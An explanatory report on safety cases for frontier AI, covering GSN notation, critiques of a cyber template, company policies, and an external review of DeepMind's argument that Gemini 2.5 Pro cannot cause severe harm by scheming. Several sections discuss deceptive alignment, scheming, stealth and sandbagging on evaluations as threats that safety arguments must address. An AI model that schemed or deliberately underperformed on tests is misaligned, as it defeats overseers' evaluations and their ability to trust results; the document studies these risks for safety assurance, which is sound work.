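In one proposed approach, developers first identify hazards, then remove each one if possible and otherwise reduce its likelihood or severity. One example of a hazard is a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which comes from training data too large to clean completely. The developer can train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, then add "deliberative alignment", which trains it to reason about safety rules before answering. Some risk will remain,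 and a named person has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The developer records all of this as evidence for the safety case.

The critique is slightly too harsh on the 2024 proposals. Buhl and colleagues recommend starting the safety case during development, using it to choose safeguards, and updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the discussion too brief. The cyber template includes monitoring after release, but none of its claims concerns the developer's decisions in training the model.

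How much that omission matters depends on the kind of argument. If a model cannot help an attacker, how the developer trained it makes no difference, and evidence from development mainly helps a reviewer decide whether to trust the tests. Once a model has a dangerous capability, the author has to argue that safeguards or the model's own behaviour will prevent its use. Test results are weaker evidence for that because attackers will try things that the testers did not, so the York critique is strongest here.

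The comparison with aircraft is also limited because an engineer can calculate from a wing's design how much load it will bear, but nobody understands frontier models well enough to make a comparable calculation. So a developer who filters weapons research out of the training data still has to test whether the model can work out the missing steps.

### Redrawing the template in GSN

Feakins and colleagues also criticize how the template uses its notation. The template supports claim C2.2, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with three items of evidence but no argument linking them to the claim. They argue that this misses a core aspect of safety-case notation, citing Kelly's thesis on GSN.

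GSN allows a solution to support a goal directly, as in both the press argument and the York researchers' own GSN case. C2.2 could therefore be redrawn in GSN without breaking its rules.

It would still be poorly justified. The three items of evidence are a monitoring programme, a protocol for revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. None of them is evidence that novel attacks will not happen. At most, they support a claim that the developer would notice such attacks and respond in time, and that claim needs several steps:

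- G1: Novel cyberattacks that use the model will not cause unacceptable harm.
  - G2: The developer will detect these attacks. *Evidence: the monitoring programme.*
  - G3: The developer can stop them before the harm becomes unacceptable. *Evidence: the revision and emergency protocols.*
  - G4: The developer will act even if withdrawing the model is very expensive. *Undeveloped.*

Goemans and colleagues record the problems with G3 and G4 as defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, but leave the answers to whoever writes a full case. G3 is almost impossible to support if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone may have a copy.

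An author could redraw the rest of the template like this:

| In the template (CAE) | In GSN |
|---|---|
| Claim | Goal |
| Argument, such as splitting a risk into types | Strategy |
| Side-claim attached to an argument, such as C4.x | A further goal under the same strategy, or a separate confidence argument at an assurance claim point |
| Claim left without support, such as C5.x (that the template checks every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks) | Assumption |
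| Evidence | Solution |
| Term defined in an appendix, such as "technical non-expert" | Context |
| Defeater | A challenge, in the notation added in version 3 |

The main practical difference is in the second and third rows. Strategies in GSN can be omitted, but in the CAE template the side-claims are attached to the arguments, so deleting an argument would disconnect the claims the safety case relies on most. Making each side-claim a goal in GSN gives it the same prominence as the test results. Putting it in a confidence argument instead keeps the main diagram simpler, but a hurried reader may miss the side-claim.

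### A GSN case for two hazards

The GSN case by Feakins and colleagues has as its top goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Under it are two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The second is CBRN capabilities. For each, the argument splits into three branches:

- **Development:** what the developer did while building the model, such as filtering the training data.
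- **Deployment:** what protects people when the model is released, such as guardrails on its answers.
- **Post-deployment:** what the developer does while people are using the model, such as monitoring it.

These branches end in solutions that cite published research, including studies of data filtering, deliberative alignment and classifiers that block attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The case is only an illustration. The studies come from different companies and concern different models, so a developer writing a safety case for a real product would have to replace them with evidence about its own model.

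The developer would also have to fix the top of the argument. The York researchers say their two hazards are among many, so controlling them cannot show that a system causes no catastrophe. As with the press, the argument needs a goal stating that the list of hazards is complete. The top goal also lacks the word "acceptably", although Feakins and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that some risk always remains.

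A safety argument that covers the whole life of a system still depends on tests. Feakins and colleagues cite, as an example of risk reduction, work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Both figures come from tests, so a reviewer has to ask the same questions about them as about C4.x and C7.x.

### Where a general-purpose model fits in a larger case

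York's BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) argument has a place for both approaches. Habli and colleagues draw it in GSN as four modules, which are separate arguments that support one another:

- **Ethics:** the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed.
- **System:** the whole system, including its equipment and the people who work with it, is sufficiently safe throughout its life.
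- **Purpose-specific model:** a model trained for one job meets its safety requirements, which is the part that AMLAS covers.
- **General-purpose model:** the developer has dealt with the risks of particular capabilities, as shown by evaluations, audits and attempts to break the safeguards.

The ethics module is at the top and depends on one or more system modules. Each system module depends on one or more model modules, which can be general-purpose or purpose-specific. An optional arrow runs from the purpose-specific module to the general-purpose one, for cases where engineers have adapted a general model to a particular job.

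Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic assistant that a supplier has built by adapting a large language model. The argument about the language model supports the argument about the adapted version, which in turn supports the argument about the hospital's system, including how clinicians check the assistant's advice. The cyber template would fit into the module for the language model. It has no equivalent of the ethics module because Goemans and colleagues assume that somebody has already weighed the benefits and decided how much risk is acceptable.

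Habli and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model does no harm on its own. To make a biological weapon with a model's help, a person also needs intent and resources. An argument about dangerous capabilities therefore already depends on assumptions about society, and the BIG structure has a place to state and defend them. But the developer of a model on general release does not know most of the systems that will use it. The developer can complete the general-purpose module, but the system modules depend on thousands of other organisations, many of which will never write one.

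### Should developers write safety cases at all?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases* (2025) that safety cases should not be the main way for companies to be open about risk. He expects them to have "bad epistemic effects" because researchers whose task is to argue that a model is safe would become worse at judging the truth. He thinks the effect would be worse at an AI company, which would want to look good and very likely wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case. He prefers a risk report that gathers the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff. Outside experts with no financial stake would review it and, ideally, write it.

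Greenblatt considers the objection that this is too lenient on companies. A company can avoid looking for problems, so it may report "no compelling evidence" of risk when the honest conclusion is that nobody can show the model to be safe. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. But he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad safety cases, and doubts that pointing out their flaws would lead to strong action.

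Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already does what Greenblatt asks, since developers should gather evidence about risk throughout development. They read his complaint as support for their own criticism of cases written at release. This answers only part of his objection, because an author who starts earlier is still arguing for a conclusion fixed in advance, and the company has the same incentives. Greenblatt is also less opposed to safety cases than their reply suggests, since he thinks developers should plausibly write one and include it in the risk report for others to criticise.

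Clymer and colleagues had suggested another remedy, in which reviewers would read a "risk case" against the system alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection shows that adding a risk case would fail to correct the bias Greenblatt describes.

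### What companies have committed to

As of 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included safety cases in their plans for more capable models, according to the AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI*. Anthropic planned to write "affirmative cases", and one of Google DeepMind's levels of protection called for a red-teamed safety case. Feakins and colleagues also list version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (2025) among the frameworks that include safety cases.

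Anthropic has since changed its approach. Its earlier policy required an affirmative case once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. The inability argument was therefore becoming weaker. The company published a report on the model's sabotage risk, and rewrote the whole policy two weeks later.

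Under version 3.4, in force from July 2026, Anthropic commits to publishing Risk Reports, which cover its models' capabilities, the threats they might pose, the safeguards and the overall risk. It aims to have independent outsiders review them. These reports are closer to Greenblatt's proposal than to a traditional safety case, although Anthropic writes them itself. Anthropic still recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at certain thresholds, but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The recommendations let developers choose how to argue, so they don't require GSN or CAE.

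### Unsolved questions

Researchers at the AI Security Institute do not think anyone can yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list four open questions about method: how to word the top claim, which notation works best, how to measure confidence in an argument, and how far arguments and evaluations generalise. In its 2024 programme, the institute was also unsure how much formal structure is appropriate, and expected the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments. It planned to write templates that cover many systems, and "sketches" of individual safety cases, guessing at the details so that others could look for flaws.

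The remaining questions on the list are technical: how far developers can rely on capability evaluations, whether they are drawing out a model's full abilities, and whether future models could sandbag. Giving C4.x and C7.x their own rectangles in a GSN diagram can make these doubts easier to see, but only experiments can resolve them.

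## Reviewing a safety argument, and what is known about whether the method works

Someone other than the author has to decide whether a safety argument justifies using the system. The GSN standard includes a review procedure for this, which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group arranges from the easiest checks to the hardest:

1. Understand the argument. The reviewer picks out the claims, strategies, evidence and context, and checks that each shape contains what it should.
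2. Check the structure. The reviewer looks for circular reasoning, goals with no support, and evidence that supports nothing. Software can do some of this.
3. Check that the author has explained enough. If a term or a step is unclear, the reviewer asks for more context or a strategy before going on.
4. Criticise the reasoning. The reviewer asks whether the premises, if true, are strong enough to support the conclusion.
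5. Audit the evidence. The reviewer checks that each cited document exists, that it shows what the goal above it claims, and that competent people produced and checked it.

A reviewer who finds a serious fault at one step may as well stop there, because an explanation the author left out at step 3 may be the only reason the argument looks weak at step 4.

Step 4 needs the most expertise. The working group lists six things to examine:

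| What to examine | Typical problem |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The conclusion is about all hazards, but the evidence is about some of them |
| Dependency | Two analyses seem to confirm each other but start from the same flawed model of the system |
| Definition | The claim is too narrow to be useful, such as "The system is safe on Tuesdays" |
| Directness | The author cites a good development process as evidence that the product is safe |
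| Relevance | Engineers ran the tests on an earlier version of the software |
| Robustness | The system only just meets its target, so slightly different evidence would reverse the conclusion |

Reviewers also have to think of facts that the author left out. Some of these contradict a claim outright, such as an incident report for a failure that has supposedly never happened. Others leave the premises true, but the conclusion no longer follows from them. For example, a driver travelling at 80 mph is probably breaking the speed limit, but not on a private road. Reviewers can always imagine more exceptions like this, so they must judge which ones to pursue.

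### Recording doubts on the diagram

An assurance claim point is a small solid square that marks a link to a separate confidence argument. Its position shows what that argument is about. In the standard's insulin-pump example, the pump's design document is a context. A square on the context itself links to an argument that the document is trustworthy, which covers doubts such as whether engineers used the right version. A square on the arrow to the context links to an argument that the document is appropriate here, which covers the possibility that a patient has altered the pump. For each doubt, the author looks for evidence that the problem has occurred and considers how badly it would damage the main argument. For the altered pump, the author replies that no tampering has been reported and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it.

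Version 3 also has a notation for disagreement, called the dialectic extension. A reviewer draws a dashed arrow from a goal or solution to any shape or arrow they dispute. A cross over the target marks it as defeated. The author can challenge the objection in turn, and if that succeeds, the cross moves from the target to the objection.

The arrows from a goal to its supporting goals form a single inference, so a reviewer can't challenge just one arrow. The reviewer has to challenge the strategy, adding a strategy if there isn't one. Once somebody has challenged a strategy, it has to stay, even if the author could otherwise have deleted it.

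The notation does not specify how a defeat affects the rest of the argument. If one of three supporting goals is defeated, the goal above might be false or just less well supported. The working group leaves this to expert judgement and suggests recording the reasons in the accompanying text. Some teams may draw the cross as soon as anyone raises a challenge, and others only after considering the challenge, so a reader needs to know which convention applies.

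### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with two branches. Let H be severe harm by scheming, S be stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and A be basic situational awareness, which is roughly a model's ability to know its own circumstances and use that knowledge. Then:

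P1: H → (S and A)  
P2: not S, or not A  
Therefore: not H

The argument is logically valid, because if severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks one, the harm cannot happen. A critic therefore has to dispute a premise.

A valid safety argument can still leave its conclusion in doubt. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, points out that an author can make a safety argument deductive by replacing "hazard identification was done adequately" with "all hazards have been identified". The conclusion then necessarily follows from the premises, but it is still uncertain whether all hazards have been identified.

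P2 in DeepMind's case would be hard to draw in GSN, because all the arrows leaving a goal make up one inference and core GSN has no symbol for "either is enough" (the solid diamond works only in patterns). An author could write "or" in the text of a goal and put "lacks stealth" and "lacks situational awareness" under it, but the diagram would show only that the two together are enough. If a reviewer crossed one out, nobody could tell from the diagram that the goal above was still supported.

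Barrett and colleagues would rather remove the "or". The CAE guidance they follow discourages such arguments because an author often needs both branches to provide enough confidence. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer can be 96% sure that it lacks at least one:

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96

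But if the model deliberately underperformed on both sets of tests, both results would be wrong. If the two claims are always either both true or both false, the reviewer can be only 80% sure.

They also suspect that a model with only one of the abilities could cause severe harm. For example, people might give a model information about its situation that it could not have worked out itself. P1 would then become H → (S or A), and DeepMind would have to show that the model lacked both abilities.

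### What the outside reviewers found

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then split up to check the logic, the cited literature and the tests. They worked in CAE, using the Assurance 2.0 method, which aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

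They soon found that the safety case does not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Under the GSN standard's procedure, the missing definition could have halted the review at step 3. Barrett and colleagues say that, with closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

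The definition affects the reviewers' main objection to P1. DeepMind claims that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, to show that scheming would require exceptional stealth. The reviewers offer two counter-examples, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

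Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike outage exceeds it, but might not count as significant harm to humanity. It was also an accident, whereas scheming is deliberate. In GSN, the exchange could look like this:

- G1: Severe harm by scheming requires top human-level stealth.
  - G2: People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.
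    - *Challenge to G2:* the CrowdStrike outage.
      - *Answer to the challenge:* the outage was an accident, and G1 is about deliberate harm.

The answer only partly works. G2 does not mention intent, so by the reviewers' definition the outage contradicts it. DeepMind could limit G2 to deliberate harm, but would then need evidence about sabotage by employees. The diagram in its safety case cites "threat modelling and examples" at this point, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people. If G2 is rejected, G1 may still be true, but the argument no longer supports it.

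The team also wrote three counter-cases, which argue that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion, not that the model will cause harm.

- **Evaluations.** The tests cannot establish that the model lacks the two abilities. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness measure much the same thing, and DeepMind does not rule out deliberate underperformance.
- **Human oversight.** DeepMind does not say in practical terms what the oversight consists of. Comparing a model with an employee is also doubtful, because a model can work faster and produce more than people can check.
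- **Product assurance.** Tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation and its processes, which aviation and the nuclear industry also require. The York critique of frontier safety cases makes a similar point.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. Their criticisms are less serious if the case was exploratory research, and they praise DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its misalignment thresholds exploratory and sets no explicit risk-acceptance criteria for them. Google DeepMind introduced "tracked capability levels" on April 17, 2026, and the framework now has one for stealth and situational awareness. A critic calls that level's definition "notably vague" in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier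 Safety Framework v3.1*.

The review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps from published documents alone. It is weaker evidence for a process that takes four person-months, because the members noticed many of the problems when they first read the case.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

A safety case can also fail with fatal results. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review for the government, concluded in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible for the safety case had treated it as a paperwork exercise and assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

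Defenders of safety cases can reply that these people did the work badly. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them, and he recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house and calling them "risk cases". But if organisations often do the work badly, the method has a problem too, and we can't tell from one disaster how often that happens.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that people who write safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, which is similar to Greenblatt's worry about AI companies but more general. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

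Leveson's remedy is to try to show that the system is unsafe, as Barrett and colleagues did in their review. The GSN standard also recommends challenging an argument while writing it, and authors can record the results using the dashed arrows. An author can still choose weak challenges and defeat them all, so the remedy works better when someone else chooses the challenges.

### Evidence that the method works

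It is hard to test whether safety cases make systems safer. Graydon and Holloway (2016) point out in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that accidents are rare and that organisations usually keep their safety arguments confidential. British industries also adopted safety cases alongside other reforms, so even if accidents then became less common, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

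It should be easier to test whether GSN helps people understand an argument. Researchers could plant the same mistakes in a GSN version and a prose version of one argument, give each version to a different group of engineers, and count how many mistakes each group finds. The working group names better comprehension as the key benefit of an explicit notation like GSN, but cites no experiment to support this.

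There is also a lack of evidence that making arguments more formal, for example by writing the claims in symbolic logic, improves them. Graydon searched four digital libraries and found twenty papers that proposed this. Few made explicit claims about the benefits, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. Many of the managers, operators and engineers who need a safety argument could not read one written in symbolic logic.

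### Putting a number on confidence

If a reviewer could calculate how much confidence an argument deserves, a regulator could require a minimum level. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for calculating this confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of a conclusion from the probabilities of the things it depends on. Six represented uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one took weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced each technique's published example where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense.

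They found counter-examples to nine of the twelve techniques. The other three did not pass the test. Two had no reproducible worked example, and the third's example was unsuitable for modification.

One of the nine techniques calculates confidence that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. This depends heavily on whether A and B are the only hazards:

| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
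|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

A reviewer who was almost certain that the list was incomplete would still get a confidence of 86% in the system's safety.

Another technique produces very different ratings depending on how engineers group hazards. In a case with 21 hazards, one of which had very poor evidence, it rated support for the safety claim at 0.765 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, the rating fell to 0.079, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed.

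Developers had tested only two of the techniques on people. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. Their ratings differed from those the technique calculated by 0.66 to 1.10 points, depending on the type of argument, which was about as much as the students' own ratings changed when they repeated the task. This is encouraging, but the researchers used the same data to tune the technique and to test it. The study of the other technique only surveyed opinions. After watching a presentation, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral.

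Supporters of these techniques could reply that the counter-examples are extreme and that a technique may still be right most of the time. Graydon and Holloway accept this is possible but say only empirical studies could show it. They suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different but equally acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether high-scoring systems have fewer accidents. Some newer methods avoid the published counter-examples, but they would still have to pass these tests.

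For now, numbers are more useful for finding weak points than for deciding whether to release a system. The 66% calculated earlier for the cyber template illustrates how doubts add up, and a regulator shouldn't treat it as a measurement. Two of DeepMind's outside reviewers weighed the test results using confirmation theory, which compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. They found that the exercise made them examine the evidence carefully, but that its outputs were "not directly useful".

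### Arguments written by software

Researchers have also tried to automate the writing of safety arguments. In work that Graydon reviews, Basir, Denney and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove facts about a program and then converted the proof into a GSN diagram. In 2009 they hoped to generate a comprehensive safety case for the program, but found that direct conversion produced far too much detail. By 2012 they were generating only the parts about software and combining them with hand-written arguments about the rest of the system.

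A large language model can draft a GSN argument in ordinary English without starting from a proof, which makes it easier to use but doesn't guarantee that the claims are true. A model could cite a plausible test report that does not exist, and the diagram might still pass the first three steps of a review. Reviewers would therefore need to take particular care with step 5, the audit of the evidence.

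Asking a model for objections is less risky, because a reviewer can easily discard a bad one, but even a long list can leave out an important one.
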